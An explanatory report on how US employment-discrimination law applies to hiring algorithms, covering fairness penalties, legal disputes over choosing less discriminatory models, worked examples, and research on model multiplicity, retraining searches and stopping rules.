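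A fairness penalty goes further, because the gap influences the model while it is learning. Training normally looks for the settings $\theta$ that make the fewest errors. With a penalty, it looks for the settings that minimize

$$\text{error}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lvert s_A(\theta) - s_B(\theta)\rvert$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' selection rates in the training data and $\lambda$ is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose the current model is wrong about 30% of people and has a gap of 10 points, while another is wrong about 31% and has a gap of 5 points. With $\lambda$ below 0.2, training prefers the current model, and above 0.2 it prefers the other one. So the developer has put a price on the gap, and at a high enough price it gives up accuracy to close it.

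That trade weakens the defense that the new model is just as good. The penalty can also lead the model to score a trait higher because group B tends to have it. King and Wang note that a model without access to race may use attendance at a historically Black college as a proxy for it. A penalty could then raise those applicants' scores for a reason unrelated to performance, which a rejected applicant could call a disguised racial preference. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of fairness constraints is debated.

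King and Wang propose that the developer consider only models whose selections from the training data include at least as large a share of women as the current workforce does. They argue that this isn't a quota, because the constraint applies only during development. When the model is used on real applicants, the share of women it selects may be higher or lower.

Of the five techniques, the statute plainly prohibits only separate thresholds. It also plainly prohibits adding points to one group's scores or ranking applicants only against others of their own race or sex.

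### Is choosing the smaller gap a form of discrimination?

Black and colleagues think choosing the less discriminatory of several equally accurate models is ordinary model design. The developer compares the models on past data, so it makes no decision about any current applicant. Because no single model is correct, nobody can expect an employer to use a particular one, and the chosen model has not replaced a better one. They distinguish this from the admissions policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, in which race tipped decisions about individual students. They accept that racial quotas are illegal and that the legality of some newer techniques is unclear.

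King and Wang write that an employer must adopt an alternative that a plaintiff has proved, yet may reasonably fear a reverse-discrimination suit if it adopts the same procedure on its own. They still think it may do so if it has a strong basis in evidence that the alternative exists, and that a computer search can supply this evidence.

King and Wang would require the employer to meet the *Ricci* standard, while Black and colleagues see no discrimination to justify. The difference matters when the alternative model is slightly less accurate. No court has settled how close in accuracy an alternative must be, so an employer cannot easily tell whether its evidence is strong enough.

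The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view in its June 2026 opinion. It considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of some group will lose places as a result. On that view, choosing a model because it has the smallest racial gap is illegal even if it is exactly as accurate as the others, and so is dropping a feature to reduce the gap.

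The opinion cites little authority for applying this rule to private employers. It relies on *Callais*, the 2026 voting rights case, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Both cases concerned government decisions. The opinion also does not reconcile the rule with step three, which the Office keeps. An employer that accepts an applicant's proposed alternative usually does so to narrow a disparity, so under the rule it would be discriminating by complying with the statute.

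On existing precedent, Black and colleagues have the better argument about equally accurate models. In *Ricci*, New Haven denied promotions to identifiable people who had studied for months, which is very different from a developer comparing models on old data. But the passage in *Ricci* about designing tests supports their argument less than they need. The Court wrote of giving everyone a fair opportunity, which may not include choosing a test by its predicted racial results, and it did not have to decide that question.

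None of these cases involved machine learning. Courts have barred employers from keeping separate lists by race and from discarding results because of a disparity alone, but have given them some room to redesign a test for future applicants. No court appears to have ruled on a fairness penalty or on using disparity as a tiebreaker between models. *Ricci* left open whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution, which matters most to public employers. The admissions case now before the Supreme Court could affect how judges treat neutral rules with a racial purpose.

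An employer choosing a model in the meantime has to consider that rejected applicants from either group might sue. The EEOC used to advise employers in its affirmative action guidelines that they could act on "actual or potential adverse impact," but it rescinded the guidelines in June 2026. Records showing that an employer chose a model for its smaller racial gap could help the employer defend a suit by a rejected applicant from group B, but could be the main evidence against it in a suit by one from group A.

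## Can the same disparity arise whether or not a better algorithm exists?

Yes, the same disparity can arise either way, as the running example shows. The hiring algorithm advances 480 of 1,200 applicants in group A and 240 of 800 in group B. These counts could arise if every other algorithm would do worse, if retraining would make the algorithm both more accurate and more even-handed, or if a better selection of applicants exists but no model built on the vendor's data could produce it. An auditor who has only the counts cannot tell which case applies.

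To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each applicant is either qualified, meaning they would do the job well, or unqualified. The employer has 720 places at the next stage and wants to fill as many as possible with qualified people.

### Three cases with the same counts

Suppose 480 people in A and 240 in B are qualified, and the algorithm advances all of them and nobody else. Any other list of 720 people would replace at least one qualified person with an unqualified one. To give both groups a selection rate of 36%, the employer would have to reject 48 qualified people from A and advance 48 unqualified people from B. No alternative is as good, so an applicant would lose at step three.

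**Fixable mistakes.** Here 36% of each group is qualified, and the algorithm makes errors in both:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and advanced | 360 | 190 | 550 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Qualified and rejected | 72 | 98 | 170 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 648 | 462 | 1,110 |

Suppose the job is in sales, and the vendor records both processing speed and sales experience but trained a model that relies on speed. Among the people it advanced are 48 fast applicants from A who have never sold anything and would do badly. Among those it rejected are 48 slower applicants from B with years of experience who would do well. A model that used both features would swap them without knowing anyone's group. Both selection rates would become 36%, and 598 of the 720 choices would be correct instead of 550. (Real applicants would not divide this neatly,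 but only the net change matters.)

In the limited-features case, the people and the errors are the same as in the fixable case, but the vendor has recorded only whether each applicant is fast or slow. The algorithm advances the 720 fast applicants. About 76% of them are qualified, compared with 13% of the slow ones.

A model built on this one feature cannot distinguish between two fast applicants, so it can narrow the gap only by selecting at random. To halve the gap and still fill 720 places, it would advance a random 68% of the fast applicants and 18% of the slow ones, for about 405 correct choices. To remove the gap, it would have to advance a random 36% of everyone, for about 259. The list with 598 correct choices still exists, but no model built on processing speed alone can produce it. Even a model that also used group membership, which Title VII forbids, would make only about 522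 correct choices if it advanced the groups at equal rates.

| | Perfect selection | Fixable mistakes | Limited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, A and B | 480 and 240 | 480 and 240 | 480 and 240 |
| Qualified, A and B | 480 and 240 | 432 and 288 | 432 and 288 |
| Correct choices now | 720 | 550 | 550 |
| Correct choices at equal rates, using the recorded features | At most 672 | At least 598 | About 259 |

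Performance records for all 2,000 people would distinguish perfect selection from the other two cases, but not fixable mistakes from limited features. Those two cases have the same number of people in each group who were qualified, advanced, or both. They differ in what the vendor recorded about each applicant.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved a related result about fairness. They constructed two imaginary populations. In one, the most accurate score combines a useful record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is a directly predictive feature that differs between groups, such as income in a loan decision. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. Yet group, outcome and score have the same joint statistics in both populations,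 so no test that uses only those three can tell them apart. They asked whether a score is fair rather than whether a better one exists, but both answers depend on facts outside the statistics.

### How realistic are these cases?

No hiring algorithm is right about all 2,000 applicants, and most vendors record more than one feature. But it is quite plausible that a model already uses nearly all the useful information in its features, which is a milder version of the limited-features case.

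Black and colleagues allow for this when they argue that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists. Model multiplicity guarantees an equally accurate model with different predictions only while the current model falls short of the best accuracy that its features permit. The algorithm has reached that maximum in both the perfect case (100%) and the limited-features case (83%). So an auditor cannot infer from 83% accuracy alone that an algorithm has room to improve.

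Below the ceiling, the guarantee is only that another equally accurate model makes different predictions, and these may not narrow the gap. For example, a new model might replace 20 people from group A with 20 others from group A, leaving the gap unchanged. Black and colleagues respond that a company would need luck to have chosen the model with the smallest gap among all the equally accurate ones. That is a good reason to expect that the gap could be narrowed for most models, though perhaps only slightly.

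Suppose that before counting anyone, an auditor believes from experience with similar software that 80% of such algorithms have a meaningfully better alternative. If the selection counts are equally likely whether or not a better alternative exists, she should still put the probability at 80% after seeing them. The counts do rule out equal selection rates, which would leave no gap for an alternative to reduce.

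### When the employer has seen some outcomes

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what can be proved from outcome records that cover only the people a decision-maker selected. They ask whether, for some possible values of the missing outcomes, no other rule would do at least as well as the current algorithm on accuracy for each group and on the size of the gap, and better on at least one of them.

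The missing outcomes could be filled in endless ways, but Liu and colleagues show that it is enough to check the case where the algorithm was right about everyone whose outcome is missing. This case is the hardest for a challenger. If another rule beats the algorithm even then, the researchers can construct a single rule that is more accurate for both groups, without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be.

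An auditor who has only the four counts doesn't know any of the outcomes. If she fills them all in this way, the running example becomes the perfect case, so she can never rule that case out.

Outcomes for the 720 people who advanced would help show whether the disparity is fixable. In the fixable case, they would show that the 48 fast applicants without sales experience did badly. Changing the current rule only to reject those 48 would reduce errors and raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.83. The employer would not need to know how the applicants it already rejects would have performed, because both rules reject them. It would have to accept having 672 people at the next stage instead of 720.

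The theorem also assumes that the employer has seen both successes and failures among every kind of applicant. An employer that never hires anyone below a cutoff has not seen how applicants below it would perform.

### How accurate must an algorithm be before the gap is unavoidable?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give a general answer to whether a gap-free alternative exists on paper. They measure how useful a rule is to the employer by its utility:

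$$U = \text{TPR} - \lambda\,\text{FPR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the rule advances, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it advances. The number $\lambda$ is the weight the employer gives to avoiding false positives. A perfect rule has a utility of 1.

Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate (BR), the share of its members who are qualified. If rules may use lotteries, then a rule with no gap and at least as much utility as the current one exists exactly when the current utility is no higher than

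$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people.

The formula comes from starting with the perfect rule and closing its gap as cheaply as possible. In the perfect case the gap is 10 points, and there are two sensible ways to close it:

- Reject 120 qualified people from A, which brings A down to 30%. The true positive rate falls by 120/720, or 0.167.
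- Advance 80 unqualified people from B, which brings B up to 40%. The false positive rate rises by 80/1,280, or 0.0625.

With $\lambda = 1$, advancing the extra people is cheaper, so

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{1200}{720},\ \frac{800}{1280}\right](0.40 - 0.30) = 1 - 0.625 \times 0.10 = 0.9375$$

The algorithm's utility is 1, which is above the threshold, so every gap-free rule is worse. If the employer minded advancing unqualified people more than about 2.7 times as much, rejecting qualified people from A would close the gap with less loss of utility, and the threshold would fall to 0.83.

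The rule with a utility of 0.9375 advances 800 people. If the employer has room for only 720, the best gap-free list has a utility of about 0.90, so the theorem somewhat favors the challenger when places are limited.

Real algorithms fall far short of both figures. Suppose the base rates are still 40% and 30%, but only 550 of the 720 people who advance are qualified. The algorithm's utility is then 550/720 − 170/1,280, or about 0.63. The theorem guarantees a gap-free rule that is at least as good. One such rule advances all 720 qualified people and 80 others from B.

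A less discriminatory algorithm can easily exist on paper because the theorem by Laufer and colleagues covers every possible way of dividing the applicants, including rules that nobody could apply without already knowing who is qualified. They found that the limit on combining accuracy with a smaller gap matters only at extremely high accuracy, and they caution that a reasonable model cannot reach every combination that is possible on paper. Their theorem is a good reply to an employer who argues that different base rates make any reduction in the gap lower accuracy, but it does not give an applicant an alternative algorithm to present in court.

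### Why better results on past data do not settle it

Instead of relying on theory, an applicant's expert could build a model that beats the vendor's on the available records, but Laufer and colleagues show that this is too easy.

Suppose the vendor's development data cover 5,000 people with known outcomes, and the 2,000 applicants have no outcomes yet. The expert writes a rule that lists all 7,000 people. It advances those in the development data who turned out well, rejects the others there, and advances all 2,000 applicants. The rule is 100% accurate on the development data and has no gap among the applicants, but it is useless for the next person who applies. Their Proposition 1 gives the general result: if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has zero disparity on another.

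No judge would accept a memorized list, but it is hard to distinguish memorizing from learning. A nearest-neighbor model, which copies the outcome of the most similar person in its training data, also gets a perfect score on that data, as does a large enough neural network.

Developers deal with this by testing models on data held out of training. Laufer and colleagues point out that in court there is no held-out data, because the expert can fit a model to any records that might be used to judge it. A judge could perhaps seal some records before the expert starts work, but the vendor may already have trained on them. Waiting for new applicants would solve that problem, but it would take a year or more to learn how the new hires had performed.

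Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance. An alternative algorithm qualifies if it is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

How to make the projection depends on the models. Two decision trees of the same depth can fairly be compared by their results on representative data. Comparing a vendor's logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, with an expert's large neural network is harder. The network may do better on the records only because it has fitted quirks that will not recur, and the vendor may have chosen the simpler model because it had little data. Laufer and colleagues offer no formula for such comparisons and expect courts to decide them case by case. Opposing experts will probably argue over them, much as they do over validation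 studies.

Whether a better algorithm appears to exist can also depend on which data are used. Suppose a vendor had two models that looked identical in development and released one, and the applicants' records later show that the other would have had a smaller gap. An expert with those records can identify the better model in hindsight. Laufer and colleagues favor using only development data to decide whether the vendor did something wrong, and all the data to decide what the employer should use from now on. They leave open what a court should do when the two answers conflict.

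Title VII's requirement that the employer "refuses" the alternative somewhat supports the narrower choice. In *Jones*, the First Circuit asked whether the employer had a chance to adopt the officers' proposal. It would be odd to say an employer had such a chance if nothing distinguished the better model at the time.

### Is the search too hard for a computer?

An employer might also argue that finding the least discriminatory algorithm is computationally infeasible. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is partly true, even for a firm that knows exactly how likely each type of applicant is to succeed.

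The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of positive and negative whole numbers adds up to zero. Suppose the list is 16, 10, −6, −4 and −18. Each positive number becomes a type of applicant made up of that many people from A, and each negative number becomes a type made up of that many people from B. Everyone in these five types is qualified. Members of a type have the same recorded features, so a rule must advance all of them or none. The current rule advances one other qualified person, from A, who is the only member of a sixth type. Enough unqualified people are added to make the two groups equal in size, and they share one type that isn't worth advancing.

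The current gap is one person. Any rule that keeps that person leaves a gap at least as large, and without that person the gap is an even number. So a rule with a smaller gap must advance equal numbers from each group. Finding one means finding numbers on the list that add up to zero, such as 10, −6 and −4. A list of 60 numbers has more than a quintillion combinations.

Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly, and finding one would give a quick method for a large class of other problems. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it in late November as still unsolved.

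The difficulty largely disappears if courts ignore trivial improvements, as Laufer and colleagues propose. Suppose there are 1,000 types of applicant, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the gap is too small to matter. A program can round each type's contribution to the gap to the nearest 0.0001 points, which leaves about two million possible totals. It then goes through the types one at a time and records the highest utility it can reach at each total. This takes around two billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes, and the result is within 0.1 points of the best possible gap.

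The hard instances in the proof depend on differences of one or two people in populations that can be astronomically large. An employer with a 10-point gap is not in that position, so computational hardness would be a weak excuse for not looking for a less discriminatory algorithm. Missing information would be a better excuse. The proof assumes that each applicant's chance of success is known, but real vendors have to estimate it from limited data, and more computing does not help when the features lack the necessary information.

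### Three meanings of "exists"

People who argue about whether a better algorithm exists often mean different things:

| Meaning | Perfect selection | Fixable mistakes | Limited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On paper:** some other list of the same applicants is as good, with a smaller gap | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Learnable:** a model trained on the available data should do as well on new applicants, with a smaller gap | No | Yes | No |
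| **Legally available:** the employer could lawfully adopt such a model and had the chance to | No | Depends on the facts | No |

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, explain the learnable sense with a graph that plots a model's gap against its error. Step one of a Title VII case establishes the algorithm's gap, and step two establishes its error. A curve called the Pareto frontier marks the lowest error that models of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, can reach at each gap. If the algorithm is on the curve, no alternative exists among models of that kind. If it is far above the curve, many do. An adverse-impact finding establishes only the algorithm's gap, not its error or where the curve lies.

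Cen and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the curve without building a full-size competing model. An applicant's expert would train as few as seven small models on a sample of the vendor's data, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to the size of the vendor's model. So far they have tested the formula on synthetic data, and they cannot say how courts would receive such evidence. In their theory, the models also take group membership as an input, so a curve fitted that way could include models that an employer may not lawfully use. The expert would need to leave out group membership.

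What is learnable also depends on the training process. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat retraining as a series of random draws and ask when a developer may reasonably stop. If training another model costs \$500 and the developer values each point off the gap at \$10,000, it should stop once the expected gain from another model falls below a twentieth of a point. The developer cannot know this gain exactly, so the paper's method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. A vendor could show the result to a court as evidence that more retraining was unlikely to help. The guarantee applies only to the process the vendor fixed in advance. In the fixable case, a vendor that kept retraining on processing speed alone could honestly obtain such a guarantee and never discover that sales experience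 would have closed the gap.

A model can be possible to train but not legally available. For example, a developer can calculate separate cutoffs for each group in minutes, but Title VII forbids them. A lawful model may also be unavailable if only the vendor could have built it and the vendor is not a defendant.

The conclusion that no better algorithm exists when features are limited applies only to models built on the existing data. Laufer and colleagues deliberately hold the data and the prediction target fixed, and note that a plaintiff could challenge either one or propose an alternative that is not a predictive model. When features are limited, an applicant's best proposal might be to add a question about sales experience to the application form. She would still need evidence that the answers predict sales and would narrow the gap among this employer's applicants. The officers in *Lopez*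 lost because they lacked that kind of local evidence.

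## How often do searches find an alternative algorithm?

In the best-known experiments, researchers who retrain a model many times often find a version with a somewhat smaller gap between groups and about the same accuracy, but sometimes they find none. These experiments use data on income, credit and housing, and nobody seems to have measured how often a search succeeds for hiring algorithms.

### What "almost always" rests on

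Black and colleagues reach their claim that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always exists" in two steps, neither of which involves counting algorithms.

Searches for an alternative start from model multiplicity, which means that different models can be equally accurate. If the best achievable model for ten people gets one of them wrong, there are ten such models, each wrong about a different person. With thousands of people and hundreds of errors, the number of such models is enormous, and some will make more of their errors on members of group B than others.

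The "almost always" claim rests on the second step, the argument about luck described in the previous section. A footnote supports that argument with experiments showing that many prediction problems have a large set of equally accurate models. But the paper's definition of an alternative requires a "meaningful reduction" in the gap, and the argument supports only the claim that some improvement is possible.

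This argument depends little on the disparity itself. A model with an impact ratio of 0.97 has just as many equally accurate alternatives as it would if the ratio were 0.75, and its developer is just as unlikely to have chosen the least discriminatory one by accident. A larger disparity mainly leaves more room for improvement. Black and colleagues think the room is greatest when a model has both a large disparity and a high error rate.

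They cite the outside audit of the vendor pymetrics, one of the few pieces of hiring evidence in the argument, to support the point that real models can be far from the best achievable accuracy. But a model can be wrong often and still have the best achievable accuracy, as in the limited-features case.

Black and colleagues are more cautious about how much a search will achieve. They write that a large reduction in disparity is not guaranteed, because errors can be redistributed only to a limited extent, nobody knows in advance which changes will help, and searching takes resources. The shorter version of their article says that multiplicity guarantees an alternative "in many cases." They also note that a model may narrow the gap between white and Black applicants while widening the one between white and Hispanic applicants. If each of three such gaps were equally likely to narrow or widen,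 independently of the others, only about one retrained model in eight would narrow all three.

Their practical examples are the lender Upstart, whose monitor found several alternatives, and an experiment by Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova on a tool that predicts criminal risk. The experiment found models with accuracy within 1% of the original's and a racial gap in selection rates more than 10% lower. But Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that the method produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each decision. They doubt that a lender could use it, because a rejected applicant could reapply until a more favorable model came up.

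People who run such searches commercially have long reported mixed results. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes finding a less discriminatory model "in many (but not all) cases." With older statistical models, a bank could only add or drop variables, such as by swapping one type of credit score for another. Machine learning gives developers many more settings to change.

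### Retraining the same model 10,000 times

Laufer and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a simple search works, using two public datasets. The task in Adult is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit is much smaller, and the task is to predict who is creditworthy.

They split each dataset into three parts: one to train models, one (the evaluation data) to choose among them, and one (the test data) to see how the chosen model did on new people. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions on random samples of the first part. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, they also tried changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

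The researchers then simulated a developer who drew 100 of these versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on the evaluation data, and checked it on the test data. They repeated this 2,000 times. The changes in the table compare the chosen version with the average of the versions drawn, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, as in the previous section.

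| Data and model | What varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility | Search picked the version with the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Sample | −4.5* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Sample | −1.7* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | Seed | −0.6* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | Sample | −1.0* | +0.012* | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | Sample | −0.2 | −0.001 | 1.1% |
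| German Credit, logistic regression | Sample | −1.4 | −0.006 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest | Seed | +0.2 | −0.003 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | Sample | −0.6 | +0.003 | 1.3% |

Every search on Adult narrowed the gap, but no search on German Credit did so reliably. Logistic regression on Adult also lost a significant amount of utility, so an employer could argue that the new version was not as good. Three of the eight searches therefore reduced the gap without a significant loss of utility. Two datasets are far too few to treat three in eight as a general success rate, but these searches succeeded less often than "almost always" would suggest.

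The gains also varied a lot in size. In the running example, where the hiring algorithm advances 40% of group A and 30% of group B, cutting the gap by one point while still advancing 720 people would raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to about 0.77, and cutting it by 4.5 points would raise it to about 0.86. On both datasets the random forest had the highest utility and the widest gap, so a vendor would be most likely to choose it and a plaintiff most likely to challenge it. On Adult, retraining also improved it less than the other models.

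This search was deliberately narrow. It kept the same data, features, target and type of model, and never used the protected trait in training. Laufer and colleagues do not claim it is the best available method or that a court would find it reasonable. A developer who also tried new features or a different target might do better.

The last column is relevant to what can be proved from a vendor's records. With random forests on Adult, the developer passed over the version that turned out least disparate about two-thirds of the time. On German Credit, the developer chose that version about as often as someone picking at random from a hundred versions would. Some of these misses may be due to chance, because the test data are only a sample. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a firm for considering and rejecting a model that later looks better. Courts could run into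 this problem if they read "refuses" in Title VII to cover any option that the vendor knew about and did not choose.

### Gains that vanish on new people

The developer in this experiment misses the best version because the evaluation data give only an estimate of each model's gap. Picking the smallest estimate favors models whose estimates came out too low by chance in that sample.

Suppose the true gaps of retrained models follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point. With perfect measurement, the best of 10 models would have a gap of about 8.5 points, the best of 100 about 7.5, and the best of 1,000 about 6.8, so most of the reduction comes from the first 100 models.

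Now suppose that measurement adds an independent error to each model's gap, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The model that looks best out of 100 will then have an expected true gain of about

$$2.5 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

while its apparent gain will be about $2.5\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$.

| Measurement error | Apparent gap of the chosen model | Its true gap, on average |
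|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1 point | 6.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 3 points | 2.1 points | 9.2 points |

In the last row, the developer would report that the gap had almost disappeared, but new applicants would see very little change. The illusion is usually weaker than this, because retrained models tend to agree about most people and any error they share does not affect the ranking. It gets stronger as the evaluation data shrink, which fits the poor results on German Credit.

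Black, Gillis and Hall named the problem in *D-Hacking* (2024), by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that looks significant. A company that must report how much it reduced a disparity can, perhaps innocently, search through algorithms until the reduction looks good on the data it is using. A plaintiff's expert can do the same with the records of actual applicants.

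The usual way to check that an improvement is real is to keep some data out of the search. Auerbach, Liang, Tabord-Meehan and Okumura turned this into a formal test in *Testing the Fairness-Improvability of Algorithms* (2024). An auditor splits the sample, looks for a better algorithm in one part, and checks the improvement in the other. The test requires the true outcome for everyone in the data. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a different candidate algorithm might have passed.

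### When may a developer stop?

Since most of the gain comes early, a developer needs some way to decide when another model is not worth training. The stopping rule that Hays and colleagues propose puts a limit on the expected gain from one more model. That gain is the chance that the model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does:

$$g(u) = p(u)\,\mu(u)$$

Here $u$ is the smallest gap found so far. The developer knows neither $p$ nor $\mu$, so the rule replaces each with an upper limit:

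1. Fix the training process in advance, including its random elements and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Discard any model that falls below it.
2. Divide the cost of training one model by the value of a one-point reduction in the gap. With the previous section's figures of \$500 a model and \$10,000 a point, the threshold is 0.05 points.
3. Train a model, measure its gap on people left out of its training, and update $u$.
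4. Calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next model will do better. After $t$ models ($t$ greater than 1), with a 5% risk of error, so that $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is

$$\bar{p}_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

5. Multiply this limit by the most that the gap could fall. Without further assumptions, that is $u$ itself, since a gap cannot fall below zero.
6. Stop if the product is below the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 3.

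The developer can check the result after every model without weakening the guarantee, because the limit holds at all stages of the search at once with 95% probability. This protection requires a higher limit. Before anyone sees the results, the chance that model 61 will beat the first 60 is 1 in 61, or 1.6%, but the rule uses 11.3% in case the first 60 were unusually bad by chance.

If the best gap stays at 8 points, the rule works out like this:

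| Models trained | Limit on the chance of improvement | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 3.5 points |
| 60 | 11% | 0.90 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.59 points |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.08 points |
| 1,660 | 0.62% | 0.05 points |

So the developer would train about 1,660 models, at a cost of \$830,000. If the gaps follow the bell curve described earlier, a developer who knew that would stop at the first model with a gap below about 8.7 points, which would take about ten tries and cost roughly \$5,000. Hays and colleagues offer ways to reduce this difference. For instance, if the developer can defend the assumption that better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the average improvement can be at most half of $u$, and the search ends after about 770 models.

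A court could also use the calculation in reverse, to estimate how much a vendor valued reducing the gap. A vendor that stopped after 60 models with an 8-point gap can certify only that the next model would have reduced the gap by less than 0.90 points on average. If it was following the rule, it valued a one-point reduction at only about \$550.

The model that scores best in a search usually scores better than it really is. The theorem's guarantee assumes that this overestimate does not shrink as the search continues. Hays and colleagues consider that assumption natural, though it could fail with unusually distributed models.

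They tested the rule on the Adult dataset and on two other tasks: predicting whether people in Alabama had a job, and predicting which mortgage applications in New York led to a loan. They treated each full dataset as the whole population so they could calculate each model's true gap. They then drew samples of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on each, and repeated this 45 times for every combination of task and model type.

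The models' highest and lowest gaps were often about 20% apart, while their accuracy differed by less than 5% in almost every case. The main exception was random forests on mortgages, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%. After about 60 models, the gain from adding another was only hundredths of a percent, and in several settings the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

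The rule usually trained tens of models more than necessary, and the excess was larger with logistic regression and with the mortgage data. The extra models hardly matter when training is cheap. They estimate that renting the computers to train about four million models would have cost around \$165. They warn that lenders often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which makes each model more expensive and probably makes retrained models more alike, reducing the gains from retraining.

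### Proving that nothing better exists

Random retraining cannot show that no alternative exists, but Gillis and colleagues can show this for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. Their optimization method covers every possible choice of weights. Among the linear models that meet the lender's needs, it either finds the one with the smallest gap or proves that none has a smaller gap than the current model on the data used.

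Their definition of those needs requires more than equal accuracy. An alternative may not reject a larger share of the people who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default. The difference matters in hiring too. In the fixable case from the previous section, the algorithm rejects 170 qualified people and advances 170 unqualified ones. An alternative that rejected 100 qualified people and advanced 240 unqualified ones would be just as accurate, but it would send 860 people to interviews that have room for 720.

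Their search found avoidable gaps in several consumer finance datasets, in situations that lenders commonly face. They mention that such gaps can arise when a model is trained on people from another market or an earlier period. They also argue that faster, approximate methods can mislead an audit, because when such a method finds no alternative, the auditor cannot tell whether none exists or the method missed it.

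A proof that covers only linear models would be of little use to a court if the plaintiff's expert proposed a random forest. The proof also applies only to the features and people in the data. Still, many hiring tools are probably simple enough for this kind of search, and a vendor that used a linear model could use it to check its own model.

### Outcomes for hired people only

All of these methods require data on whether a model's predictions were right, and an employer has that data only for the people it hired. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The retraining experiments avoid it because their datasets record an outcome for everyone.

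Missing outcomes distort a search because they are the ones that matter most. To advance more people from group B, an alternative model usually has to advance some applicants whom the current one rejected. The employer has no record of how those people would have done, so neither the employer nor the applicant can show whether the alternative is as good.

In a paper first released in June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a test for whether an alternative exists in this situation. One way they handle the gap in the records is to weight some hired people more heavily. Suppose an employer hires half of the applicants with fast processing speed and one in ten of the slower ones. Each fast hire then counts as 2 applicants and each slower hire as 10. If 7 of 10 slower hires do well, the estimate is that 70 of the 100 slower applicants would have done well. Because the estimate is based on only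 ten people, it could easily be off by 15 applicants or more.

The weighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, hiring is unrelated to how well they would perform, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. The first assumption may fail because interviewers often respond to things that nobody records. A strict cutoff violates the second because the employer has no hires below it to weight.

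Without these assumptions, Liu and colleagues can still sometimes prove that a better rule exists, using the worst-case reasoning from the previous section. Their software and applications to real data were still in development in October 2026, so nobody knows yet how often the test would detect an alternative in practice. An employer that wanted better evidence could advance a small random share of low-scoring applicants and see how they performed.

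### The case for doubt

Before most of the experiments appeared, some writers doubted that these searches meaningfully reduce disparities and worried about how far a company must go to show good faith. Hays and colleagues cite Scherer, King and Mrkonich, who wrote about hiring tools and discrimination law in 2019, and Pace, who writes about lending models. Pace complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed."

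The stopping rule addresses part of that complaint, because a company can now explain why it stopped retraining. It still can't explain why it left other features or targets untried. Regulators have also been inconsistent about cost. The US housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs," and in 2023 that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

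The doubts about the size of the gains hold up fairly well for the narrowest kind of search. Retraining random forests on Adult gained half a point to one point, which would rarely change whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule. But Hays and colleagues found wide differences among models of similar accuracy, and a developer who finds an improvement of four or five points with a few hours of computing has little excuse for ignoring it. Small gains in some settings are weak evidence that searching is a waste of time in general, and often a developer can only learn how much a search will gain by running it.

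### From loans to jobs

Applying these results to hiring takes some care. Laufer and colleagues list studies in real employment settings as future work. Even the employment task in the stopping-rule experiments is to predict whether someone has a job, not whether they would do a particular job well.

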